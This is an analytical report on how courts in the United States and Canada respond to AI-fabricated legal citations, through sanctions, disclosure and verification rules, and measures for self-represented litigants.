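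The evidence that penalties are too weak is less clear. Rodriguez cites the growing number of fabrication cases, but that number could rise because more lawyers use AI, even if each user has become more careful. The deterrence calculation gives a better reason for concern, since typical fines of about $2,000 would rarely make it worthwhile for a lawyer to read every cited case.

Rodriguez proposes four changes:

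- guidance that a reasonable inquiry means confirming that each authority exists and supports the claim
- the same objective test whether a judge or an opponent raises the problem
- no 21-day withdrawal period for non-existent authorities
- power to award the opponent's fees when the judge acts alone

The objective test would have exposed Schwartz to a sanction in *Cohen* and would end the difference between New York and Boston. Fee awards would give opponents a reason to check filings and bring the rule into line with what some judges already do. But they would also make the penalty depend on the opponent's hourly rate and diligence, so lawyers who filed identical briefs could owe very different sums.

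Removing the 21-day withdrawal period is more doubtful. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer, Hillary, who tells her opponent, Hal, about his fake citations. Hal withdraws them, pays nothing, and does it again in his next brief. Without the withdrawal period, Hillary could go straight to the judge and recover her costs. But Hal would then have less reason to withdraw the citations quickly, and quick withdrawal protects the court from relying on a fake case. A narrower change would keep the period but require Hal to file a short notice saying which citations were false and where they came from. The next judge to deal with him could then see that he had done it before.

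None of the four proposals would have changed *Johnson v. Dunn*, because Rule 11 would still not cover discovery motions.

### Whether the penalties are too harsh

In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, a retired Florida judge and a law professor make the opposite complaint, that *Johnson v. Dunn* punished an honest mistake as if it were fraud (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025). The motions were routine, they did not misstate the underlying law, and the other side lost only the time it took to point out the errors. All three lawyers admitted fault, and two of them had not known that Reeves used ChatGPT. The firm had 2,400 citations from 330 other filings checked and found no more fabrications.

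One proposal would have judges rate each case as high, medium or low on four factors: the harm done, each lawyer's fault, the effort to put things right, and the need for deterrence. Low ratings would lead to a correction, a training course or payment of the opponent's fees. Judges would remove lawyers from cases or refer them to the bar only when several ratings were high.

A comparison with *Fletcher* supports their complaint about proportion. Hersh filed 21 errors, misled the judges about them and paid $2,500. The Butler Snow lawyers filed five, admitted them once challenged and received penalties that will affect them in every pending case. If anything, lawyers learn from these two outcomes that candour has little value. *Whiting* fits the framework better, since the lawyers there were both careless and defiant and paid far more than Hersh.

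Artigliere and Hamilton are less convincing on harm. The errors in *Johnson v. Dunn* did little damage because the opponent found them. A court that judges harm only after someone has caught the error rewards the filer for another person's work and ignores briefs that nobody checked.

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) is one of their own examples of sensible restraint. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge hearing a discovery dispute, found a brief's authorities persuasive, looked them up to learn more and discovered that some did not exist. He wrote that he had nearly included them in an order. He ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise or name the individual lawyers, who had apologised. He also refused the discovery their client wanted, although he recognised that she was not at fault.

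Denying a motion or dismissing a claim may deter lawyers, but the client loses the case, a harm that a focus on lawyers' careers can miss. Such a penalty is easier to defend if the client took part in the misconduct or the claim would have failed anyway, as in *Thomas v. Pangburn*. Otherwise, a fine or fee award against the lawyer puts the cost on the person who could have prevented the error.

Artigliere and Hamilton also object that Manasco's order to notify every client, opponent and judge damages cases that have nothing to do with the error. Yet notice, unlike a fine, makes other people more likely to check that lawyer's next filing. The judge in *ByoPlanet* found a narrower way to get the same benefit. For two years, the lawyer must attach the sanctions order to any new complaint he files in the Southern District of Florida.

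## Writing rules in advance: warnings, disclosure, verification and bans

Courts sanction filers only after a false citation has reached the court. Since 2023, many courts have also told filers in advance what to do about AI, some through formal rules and others through standing orders, which apply to every case before a judge or court. These rules and orders warn filers that AI makes things up, require them to disclose its use or certify that their citations are accurate, or ban its use. Some courts require both disclosure and certification.

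### What each kind of rule requires

Warnings are the mildest kind of advance rule. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), written by nine judges, warns that chatbots "do not provide the necessary guarantees of accuracy and reliability" for legal writing. It takes an honest filer a minute to read, but careless filers can ignore it. Judge Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, has said that lawyers keep claiming, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*, that they didn't know AI could invent cases. Kang sees his own standing order partly as a way to educate them, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. A published warning also helps a judge who has to find bad faith, because it makes a claim of ignorance harder to believe, although the lawyer may never have read the warning.

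Disclosure rules require filers to say whether they used AI. In the federal trial court for northern Texas, anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page", and the judge can ask which parts the AI produced. Under the rule's text on FindLaw, a party who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it came from generative AI.

*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), issued by Judge Nina Wang of the federal trial court in Colorado, requires every filing to include a certificate of "use, or non-use", signed by each person who helped to draft it. If AI drafted any of the text, the signers must also certify that a person reviewed that text and that the cited authorities are real. Wang can strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party may file it again. She had reason to require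 disclosure, because in a case against Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, one of his lawyers admitted using AI only when she raised the subject, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

A verification rule covers the accuracy of citations, whether or not the filer used AI. Anyone who signs a filing in a Florida state court now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue*, 2026). This adds little work for honest filers, who had to check anyway, but a careless filer can still sign without checking, as Peter LoDuca did with the brief in *Mata*.

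Some judges try to make it harder to certify citations without checking them, by requiring details that a filer who hadn't checked would have to invent. In an April 2026 round-up of certification orders, Yeary (2026) quotes Judge Cronan of the federal court in Manhattan, who requires filers to describe "in detail the steps taken to verify" authorities.

Bans are rare. In Ohio, Lakewood Municipal Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* forbids lawyers and self-represented litigants to use "artificial intelligence (AI) in the preparation of any filing". It also requires all parties to tell the court immediately if they discover forbidden AI use in any filing in their case, including an opponent's. But the ban does not cover information from search engines such as Westlaw, LexisNexis and Google. Westlaw's AI research tool hallucinated in tests by Magesh and colleagues, so a lawyer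 could arguably obey the ban and still include hallucinated material in a filing.

| Rule | What the filer must do | Cost to an honest filer | What a careless filer can do | What the court gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Read it | Almost none | Ignore it | Evidence that the danger was public |
| Disclosure | Say whether, and sometimes where, they used AI | Keeping track of everyone's AI use, and possible suspicion | Stay silent or deny it | A hint about which filings to check, and a second offence if the filer lied |
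| Verification | Certify that the citations are accurate | A signature, if they have already checked | Sign without checking | A specific promise that anyone can test |
| Ban | Work without AI | Loss of a useful tool | Use it secretly | An offence to punish, if someone can prove it |

Bans and disclosure rules are hard to enforce because detectors of AI-written text are unreliable. Judges usually discover a violation because the filing contains a false citation, which they could already punish without such rules.

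### From one judge's order to a patchwork

Judge Brantley Starr of northern Texas issued the best-known early order at the end of May 2023, days after the lawyers in *Mata* admitted that their cases had come from ChatGPT. Lawyers appearing before him had to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

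Other judges soon wrote their own versions, some broader. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required filers to disclose AI used "in any way" and to certify that they had verified every citation to the law or the record, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Federal Judge Issues a Standing Order*. Such wording can cover people who don't know they are using AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that Lexis and Westlaw have used AI for decades, for example to order search results.

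By February 2024, Law360 had counted 23 standing orders on AI, which covered about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges. Some courts had two or three different orders. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín in California required the lead trial lawyer to verify AI-generated content personally, and she and Kang advised lawyers to keep their prompts. Maura Grossman, a law professor, objected that lead lawyers in big cases don't usually check the citations in every motion, and that a lawyer told to save every prompt may decide not to use AI at all. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, expected lawyers who work in several courts to make mistakes because the orders differed. Grossman and Grimm preferred a single rule for each court, written with public comment.

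In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule on generative AI. Every filer would have had to certify either that they had not used it in drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis", for accuracy. A filer who did not comply could have had the document struck or faced sanctions (Strench, 2023).

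Many lawyers replied that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. A few thought the proposal too weak. Gary Sasso of the law firm Carlton Fields called it "almost worse than no policy at all" in an email among the comments published by the Fifth Circuit (2024). He complained that a lawyer could satisfy the certificate by having ChatGPT write the whole brief and asking a first-year associate to check the citations, though no experienced lawyer would have worked out the argument.

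The judges dropped the proposal in June 2024. They have since penalized AI-fabricated citations without it, as the fine in *Fletcher v. Experian* shows. The certificate might have made a difference in that case, because Heather Hersh initially denied using AI when the court questioned her, and the proposed rule would have required her to state whether she had used it when she filed the brief.

Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois went further and withdrew an order already in force. After almost a year, he had come to think it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360.

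Few judges followed him. Warnings clearly outnumber requirements and bans in Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a law firm's online tracker. In June 2026 it had 357 entries labelled as suggesting caution, 145 as requiring disclosure, verification or both, and five as prohibiting AI. The tracker includes court decisions as well as rules, and an entry can have several labels, so these numbers are not a count of rules in force. It also groups disclosure with verification, so the numbers don't show which is more common.

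A lawyer in Texas faces different AI rules in different courts. The northern federal district court requires disclosure. The eastern one used to require only self-represented litigants to verify AI-generated content. It then announced that it would extend the duty to everyone from December 2025, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). The federal appeals court that covers both districts has no special rule. According to UNC Law Library, Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock has said that the Texas Supreme Court will discuss a complete ban, while the Illinois Supreme Court expressly permits AI.

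Some courts still have no rule on AI. In June 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema said that the Alexandria division of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia did not plan to issue standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who cite non-existent cases should expect sanctions (Baker Botts, 2026).

### Two declarations in Canada

The clearest evidence on disclosure comes from Canada's Federal Court, a national trial court that hears many immigration cases. In December 2023 it began requiring a signed declaration with any document containing AI-generated content. The court's updated notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), puts the declaration in the document's first paragraph and allows it to be a single sentence identifying the paragraphs with AI-generated content.

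By November 2024 the court had received two declarations. It expected about 24,000 cases that year, and Justice Alan Diner said the judges knew that more than two had involved AI (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). Nobody knows how many cases needed a declaration, but if AI had written part of a filing in only 1% of them, two declarations would cover less than 1% of the 240 cases that needed one.

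Several things could explain the silence:

- **Nothing happened to people who said nothing.** The notice names no penalty for leaving out the declaration. Only AI users had to make one, so a filing without it looked just like a filing written by hand.
- **Honesty invited scrutiny.** The May 2024 update promised that a declaration would not by itself count against anyone. Yet Diner explained that declarations allow law clerks and opposing lawyers to check the material. A filer could believe the promise and still prefer not to attract the check.
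- **The boundary was hard to see.** A declaration is due when AI's role resembles that of a co-author. Someone who asks AI for the leading cases must declare it even after verifying every one, and so must someone who uses it to translate a decision. Someone who uses it to check grammar need not.
- **Many people may not have known.** The court resorted to explaining the rule on YouTube, where Diner's video had just over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it.

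The figures don't show which of these mattered most, and they are now two years old. They also come from an especially weak kind of rule, since filers faced no penalty for silence and the court could infer nothing from it. In northern Texas, a filer who discloses nothing thereby certifies that they used no generative AI, and in Wang's court a missing certificate is immediately obvious. Both designs should get more answers than Canada's, but neither can ensure that the answers are true.

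Most Canadian courts and tribunals have not followed the Federal Court. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 167 of the 249 had no policy on parties' use of AI in July 2026. Nineteen required disclosure, in varying detail. The Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board requires one sentence, while the Alberta Utilities Commission requires parties to identify which paragraphs involved AI and explain how they used it. Six prohibited some uses, such as AI-generated witness statements or putting confidential material into a tool, but none banned legal research with AI. The survey gives a small tribunal the same weight as a busy court, so its figures don't show how many cases fall under each approach.

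### Does disclosure point to the right filings?

The main argument for disclosure, made by Diner, is that judges and opponents have limited time and should spend it on the filings most likely to contain invented law. Whether disclosure helps them find those filings depends on who discloses.

Imagine 1,000 briefs, 500 of them written with AI. Careful lawyers wrote 400 of those 500, and 2% of those 400 contain a false citation. Careless lawyers wrote the other 100, and 30% of those do. For simplicity, assume the briefs written without AI contain none. Then 8 + 30 = 38 briefs contain a false citation.

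If half of each group discloses, the court gets 250 disclosures, and 19 of those briefs are bad. By checking a quarter of the pile it would find half of the bad ones. Now suppose that half of the careful lawyers disclose but only one in twenty of the careless ones does. The court gets 205 disclosures, of which between five and six are bad:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 200 + 0.30 \times 5}{205} = \frac{5.5}{205} \approx 2.7\%$$

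On average, 32.5 of the 795 briefs without a disclosure would be bad, or about 4.1%. A court that checked only the briefs with a disclosure would find 14% of the bad ones. Checking 205 briefs picked at random would find more, about 20%.

All of these rates are invented, but the result holds without extreme rates as long as people who check their work are much more willing to admit using AI than people who don't, which seems likely. The same bias would make disclosures unreliable as data. Courts rarely learn which tool produced a false citation. A disclosure that names the tool could fill that gap, and a standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires one under penalty of perjury. But a tool popular with candid lawyers would look more common than it is.

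Disclosure also depends on the signer knowing what colleagues did. In *Lexos* and *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers signed filings without knowing that a colleague had used ChatGPT, and could have certified in good faith that nobody had. Wang's requirement that every drafter sign would have forced the colleague in each case to choose between disclosing and lying. It would do less in a case like *Noland*, where Amir Mostafavi saw ChatGPT as a way to "enhance" drafts he had written himself, and most of the quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Under a rule that exempts grammar tools, a lawyer could sincerely think that enhancing a draft this way needed no disclosure.

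A better argument for disclosure is that it supports a sanction afterwards. Where a judge must find bad faith, a false "no AI" certificate can establish it, because the lawyer knew the truth when signing. The late Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania made a related point, telling Law360 that lawyers should be "putting their own skin in the game". But a false certificate that someone had checked the citations would work equally well, and it would also catch a lawyer who copied a fake case from an old brief.

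Critics also worry that these rules discourage responsible use of AI. Lat reports in *New Court Rules For AI* that companies that urge their outside lawyers to use AI often meet resistance, partly because the lawyers hear negative messages about it from judges. A disclosure on page one may lead a client or an opponent to think the work is second-rate, even if the judge does not. Nobody seems to have measured how much use these rules deter, so the concern is plausible but unproven. It is stronger for bans, which stop careful filers as well as careless ones from using AI.

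### The constitutional challenge in Hessert

Compulsory disclosure appears to be lawful in the United States. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff asked Wang to set aside her standing order. He argued that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, denied him due process and equal protection, and intruded on work product, which is material someone prepares for a lawsuit and can normally withhold from the other side. On 17 April 2026, she rejected these arguments as "without merit".

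The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) argues that courts may require filers to disclose AI use. Courts already make filers state a brief's word count, certify that they have sent it to the other side and reveal who paid for certain briefs by outsiders. They also restrict what lawyers may say at a hearing, and Volokh sees no reason to treat written filings differently. He allows that an order to express a viewpoint, such as adding the Pledge of Allegiance to every brief, might be unconstitutional, but considers a statement about AI use very different.

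This seems right for a yes-or-no certificate. But *Hessert* is one trial judge's brief ruling on her own order, and it doesn't bind other courts. The work-product objection would also be stronger against an order to hand over prompts, because a prompt can reveal which arguments a lawyer considered and rejected.

### The turn to verification in 2026

Ontario had already adopted a rule that does not mention AI. Its civil rules require every factum, the document that sets out a party's legal argument, to include a certificate that the authorities are authentic, whether or not anyone used AI.

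On 28 May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court took the same approach for a whole state. Its amendment to Rule 2.515 took effect on 15 June and covers everyone who signs a court filing, including people without a lawyer. The judges said they mainly wanted to replace local courts' various disclosure and certification orders with a uniform rule. The rule does not require anyone to disclose AI use. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a judge can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. National Law Review reports that the Supreme Court listed these powers to remove doubt about whether judges had them.

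Other rule-makers have moved in the same direction:

- New York's court system has proposed a policy that makes filers verify their papers and neither bans AI nor requires disclosure up front. Judges could still ask about AI later, according to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*.
- Maryland's rules committee has recommended an amendment aimed at fabricated cases, as Berman (2026), in *Suggested A.I. Rule*, notes.
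- The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver, published a rule on 20 November 2026 that will require lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations.

The Tenth Circuit's rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the harshest consequences of the three. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that judges will be able to order payments, treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal. Several of these penalties would fall on a client who had no part in the error. Wang's order, by comparison, lets a party fix a missing certificate and refile.

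New York's combination looks the most sensible. It doesn't depend on anyone volunteering information, and judges ask about AI only when the answer matters, after a false citation has been found. They can then order sworn answers that name the tool and reproduce the conversation.

### A proposal to amend Rule 11

The day after Florida acted, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, asked the national rules committee to do the same for federal civil cases. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026) proposed that filers, who already make four promises under Rule 11, also promise that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She hoped this would stop judges from issuing more standing orders to fill what they saw as a gap. Two judges in her district had issued such orders within the previous two months, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule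 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*.

The usual objection is that Rule 11 already covers fabricated citations, and in practice it mostly does. Judges imposed sanctions under its current wording in most of the cases on Rodriguez's list. But the text has a small gap. Lawyers promise that existing law supports their legal arguments, and a sound argument can still cite an invented case. The motions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, for example, did not misstate the underlying law. Under Barksdale's version, the invented citation would break the rule even if the argument was correct.

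Her wording also protects people who make honest mistakes because, like Rule 11, it requires filers to certify only what they believe after a reasonable inquiry. Barksdale's own email cites Rule 11(a) for the list of promises, which is actually in Rule 11(b). A lawyer who made that mistake in a brief after a reasonable check should not face a sanction.

The amendment would not fix other problems. Rule 11 would still not apply to discovery motions, and judges in New York acting without a motion from the opponent would presumably still need to find bad faith, because that requirement does not come from the list of promises.

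It is still unclear what the federal civil rules committee did with the proposal in October 2026. At the end of November, U.S. Courts listed an agenda book for the October meeting but no minutes. The judiciary's wider work on AI rules has gone badly. In May, the committee on evidence rules declined to advance rules on AI-generated evidence, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials moving towards shelving that effort because of the burden on lawyers, the pace of the technology and the difficulty of defining AI. Barksdale's clause avoids the problem of definition because it never mentions AI.

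### What a certificate should cover

A verification rule's usefulness depends on which errors it covers. Ontario's certificate concerns authenticity, so it is aimed at invented cases. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" plainly covers a wrong name or page, but a lawyer could argue that a real case with a correct reference is accurately cited even when it doesn't support the argument. The Tenth Circuit's wording also covers quotations. None of the three clearly covers misstated holdings, although such errors are common on Charlotin's list. A rule-maker could close that gap by having filers certify that each authority exists, contains any words quoted from it and supports the point they cite it for.

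The third promise is harder to enforce because lawyers disagree in good faith about what cases mean, so it would need to keep the protection for reasonable belief, as Barksdale did. It would also require someone to read the cases, but lawyers should read the cases they rely on anyway. A certificate confirming only that the cases exist may lead lawyers to think a database search is enough.

The Tenth Circuit's insistence on a human check has a similar purpose. It would rule out relying on other AI platforms to catch errors, as Mostafavi did. A filer can still use software to find problems, but a clean result would not be enough to justify signing the filing.

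Filers also need to know how to comply. Macintosh Zheng praises Canada's Social Security Tribunal for telling people in plain language to search for each case in a legal database, and warning them that a case they can't find may not exist. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board asks parties who find their own mistakes to fix them promptly, but almost no other Canadian policy covers this. Leniency encourages early confessions only if filers can count on it, and one judge's leniency doesn't guarantee the next filer the same treatment. A written rule could promise a lower penalty before filers decide whether to confess.

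## Dealing with people who have no lawyer

Most of the people US courts have caught citing AI-invented cases are not lawyers. According to UNC Law Library, Charlotin's list contained 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026, and self-represented ("pro se") litigants accounted for about 60% of them. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn had found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers, so 58% involved the self-represented. An early worldwide count in MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* was nearly even, with 62 self-represented litigants and 59 lawyers in 129 cases.

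People without lawyers file about a third of federal civil suits and appeals, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. They are therefore over-represented on the list, though the comparison is rough because about a third of the US cases on the list come from state courts.

### Why penalties designed for lawyers work less well

Many of the penalties in cases such as *Lexos* and *Johnson v. Dunn* depend on the filer being a lawyer. A judge can't refer a tenant who represents herself to the state bar or disqualify her from her own case, and she has no firm to train or supervise her. The judge can still fine her, but many people represent themselves because they can't afford a lawyer. A fine that a law firm could easily pay could ruin them, or the court might never collect it.

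Many people without lawyers also don't know that a chatbot can invent cases. Lawyers hear about the danger from bar associations and employers, and because they file documents for decades, one fine can change how they write hundreds of later briefs. Someone who sues a landlord once may first learn of the danger when a court punishes them, and may never file anything again.

People without a lawyer probably also rely on free tools. Liu and colleagues counted false citations from eight ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users. The newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to find without a paid database.

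Striking a self-represented litigant's brief avoids the unfairness of making a client suffer for a lawyer's mistake, but the litigant may have had no good way to check the brief.

### What judges do in practice

Of the 50 newest entries on Charlotin's list at the end of May 2026, 30 involve self-represented litigants, 24 in the United States and six in Canada. In 22 of those 30, the entry records nothing worse than a warning or an admonishment.

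| Response | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 8 | *A.T.W. v. Kentucky*: an invented case and a false quotation |
| Warning or admonishment | 14 | *Hodges v. McGough Enterprises*: five invented cases |
| Order to pay money | 3 | *Guo v. Meade Motorcars*: $100 for five invented cases |
| Filing struck, wholly or partly | 2 | *Downing v. Brown*: part of an appeal brief struck |
| Citation treated as unverified | 1 | *Arron v. Custer*: one invented case |
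| Certification with every future filing | 1 | *McNeal v. Calvin*: an invented case and a misrepresented one |
| Bar on filing without a lawyer | 1 | *Avery v. Beauzil*: an invented legal rule and a misrepresented case |

A warning is a reasonable response to a first mistake, because the filer can't plead ignorance the next time. But warnings don't always work, and *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho* appears on the list a second time, with the outcome "Warning (again)". A filer who gets a second warning learns that there was no penalty for ignoring the first.

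Judges ordered three of the 30 self-represented litigants and two of the 20 lawyers to pay money, which is 10% of each group. The lawyers' share may rise, because five of their cases were still at the order-to-show-cause stage. The two lawyers owed more, $2,000 and about $22,700, while the self-represented litigants owed $1,000, $100 and 100 Canadian dollars. The two US amounts for self-represented litigants are hard to reconcile. An Ohio appeals court imposed $100 for five fake cases generated by the chatbot DeepSeek, while a federal judge in Indiana imposed $1,000 in *Maxwell v. Michael* for one fake case and one false quotation. For comparison, filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

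Such fines are fairly rare. US courts imposed them on at least 24 self-represented litigants between mid-2023 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

Some judges remove or ignore the false material instead. In *Berg v. United Airlines*, a federal court in Colorado struck filings that the plaintiff had partly copied from an AI program. The filings included cases nobody could find in Westlaw and what appeared to be an AI-generated medical report, according to Charlotin. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, has held that its duty to give reasons doesn't require it to answer arguments with no basis in law. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2026) quotes two decisions from May 2026 in which the tribunal disregarded hallucinated authorities. The tribunal doesn't have to write a rebuttal,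 but somebody still has to discover that the cases don't exist.

The certification order in *McNeal* looks like the best of the stronger responses. It costs the filer no money, applies only to someone who has already made the mistake, and makes a second one easier to punish. The bar in *Avery* is much harsher, because a person who can't afford a lawyer may have to give up the case. It is easier to justify for someone who has ignored several warnings, but Charlotin's entry doesn't record whether this litigant had.

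### Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone

A Colorado appeals court gave an early and careful explanation of why it imposed no penalty. Alim Al-Hamim had sued his landlords over a carpet that he said smelled of cat urine. The trial judge dismissed the case, and Al-Hamim appealed with a brief that cited eight invented cases alongside real ones. The appeal judges couldn't find those eight cases and ordered him to supply copies or explain why they shouldn't sanction him. He admitted using AI, apologised and said he had failed to inspect the brief.

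In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC*, Lipinsky (2024) wrote for the court that people without lawyers must follow the same procedural rules as everyone else. He gave little weight to the possibility that Al-Hamim hadn't known the risk of AI-fabricated citations. The brief dated from June 2024, more than a year after news outlets across the country had covered *Mata*.

The judges nevertheless decided that a fine or dismissal would be disproportionate. No Colorado appeals court had dealt with the problem before, nothing showed that Al-Hamim had cited fake cases before, and he had accepted responsibility. The landlords' lawyers had neither pointed out the fake cases nor asked for their fees. Lipinsky contrasted the case with *Kruse v. Karlen*, in which a Missouri court dismissed the appeal of a self-represented litigant whose brief had also broken several other rules.

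The judges did refuse to let Al-Hamim file a corrected brief. They also warned lawyers and self-represented litigants that future hallucinations might bring sanctions. Colorado lawyers probably heard about that warning, but a tenant preparing a first appeal is unlikely to read the court's earlier opinions.

The invented cases don't seem to have decided the appeal. Al-Hamim argued in his brief that the carpet had made his bedroom unusable, but he had left this out of his original complaint, so the judges could not consider it. A lawyer would probably have included it, and a chatbot might have helped if he had asked early on which facts such a claim needs.

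### Better access and a heavier burden

Sookman points out that AI can help people without lawyers understand procedures, organise documents, prepare chronologies and fill in forms. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better complaints and better-informed replies to motions to dismiss. She has also read a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" until she found that it cited non-existent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

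Many more people now file suits without a lawyer. Levy and Shah, two doctoral students, found that self-represented litigants who were not prisoners brought about 11% of federal civil cases from 2005 to 2022 and 16.8% in 2025. Their suits rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The growth is clearest in simple cases, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, which is consistent with AI causing much of it. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers set up the detector.

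There is less evidence that these people are winning. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites some research finding that AI has had little effect on outcomes, and other data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal. If that rate still held, the roughly 18,500 extra suits in 2025 would produce about 740 more wins and 17,750 more losses. The mix of cases has changed since then, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. Some people with good claims would get a remedy they could not have pursued before, while many more defendants would pay lawyers to answer claims that fail.

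False citations add to that cost, and an opponent has little chance of recovering it from someone with no money. Heavier sanctions might reduce the errors, but Liu and colleagues warn that they could also deter self-represented litigants from using AI at all. Wealthier parties, who have the databases and staff to check the results, would keep using it.

### What Canada's free database changes

The Ontario tribunal said checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII", and it could assume that anyone with an internet connection could do one. CanLII covers recent decisions well enough that if a supposed 2019 decision isn't there, it probably doesn't exist.

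Liu and colleagues argue that US courts can't reasonably assume the same. US opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and CourtListener is incomplete, which also limits checking software. A self-represented litigant who can't find a case on CourtListener may have to risk either leaving out a real case or citing a fake one.

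But litigants could catch many errors despite those gaps. All eight of Al-Hamim's invented citations, such as 967 P.2d 150, were to printed law reports rather than Westlaw numbers. CourtListener's free lookup would probably have returned nothing, or a different case, for most of them. Al-Hamim said he had not inspected the brief at all.

Canada's record also suggests that free access isn't enough. Macintosh Zheng (2026) counted 111 Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, and the count had reached 186 by early July. Canada has about an eighth of the US population, so a comparable US figure would be about 1,500, well above the 1,058 cases on Charlotin's list in June. The two researchers count differently, and CanLII, Canada's free case-law database, helps tribunals detect fakes as well as helping filers avoid them. Canada may therefore have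 fewer errors per filing than these counts suggest, but they are no evidence that a free database solves the problem.

### Three remedies and the evidence for them

Making all US case law free would help people who already know they should check. They could also ask an AI assistant to search it. Hicks describes a connector from Free Law Project that lets several popular assistants look up real cases in CourtListener while they answer. But users have to set it up, so it probably won't reach people who don't know they need it.

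A checking tool in the court's filing system would reach people without lawyers even if they had never heard of hallucinations. False alarms would be a bigger problem for them than for lawyers, who can confirm in Westlaw that a flagged case is real. A self-represented litigant might just delete the citation. The tool should therefore show what it found when it looked up each citation, explain that a case it can't find may still be real, and let the person file anyway.

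Guidance is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to improve. Many Canadian courts only tell people to be careful with AI, verify citations and take responsibility for what they file. Macintosh Zheng prefers the Social Security Tribunal's plain instructions on how to search, because many self-represented litigants don't know where to look. A US version would need to specify which free database to try first and whom to ask if nothing comes up. It should also tell people to read each case they find. These instructions would probably work best on the filing form, where people can't easily miss them.

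There seems to be no published test of whether any of the three reduces false citations. New cases on Charlotin's list fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin attributes the drop mainly to better AI models and tools, and the quarterly totals combine lawyers' cases with everyone else's.

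A court or tribunal could test guidance fairly cheaply by adding it to the filing instructions for a random half of self-represented litigants, then checking the citations in both groups' filings. If 10% of filings normally contained an invented case and the guidance halved that rate, the court would need about 430 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

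## Checking the court's own decisions

Invented law can do more harm in a ruling than in a brief, because a ruling binds the parties and later courts may follow it. False citations have entered rulings because some judges adopted a party's text and others issued drafts that their staff had prepared with AI.

### Adopting a party's text

Trial judges often let one side write a proposed order, a draft ruling that the judge can edit and sign. This saves time, but an advocate wrote the draft, and a judge who signs it without checking adopts any errors in it.

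That seems to have happened in a Georgia divorce. Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after notifying her only by publication, a method meant for people who can't be found. She had moved to Texas, and she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the state's appeals court noted that the order appeared to be the work of Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had already cited the same two cases in a filing (Watkins, 2025). It made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the invented cases into the order.

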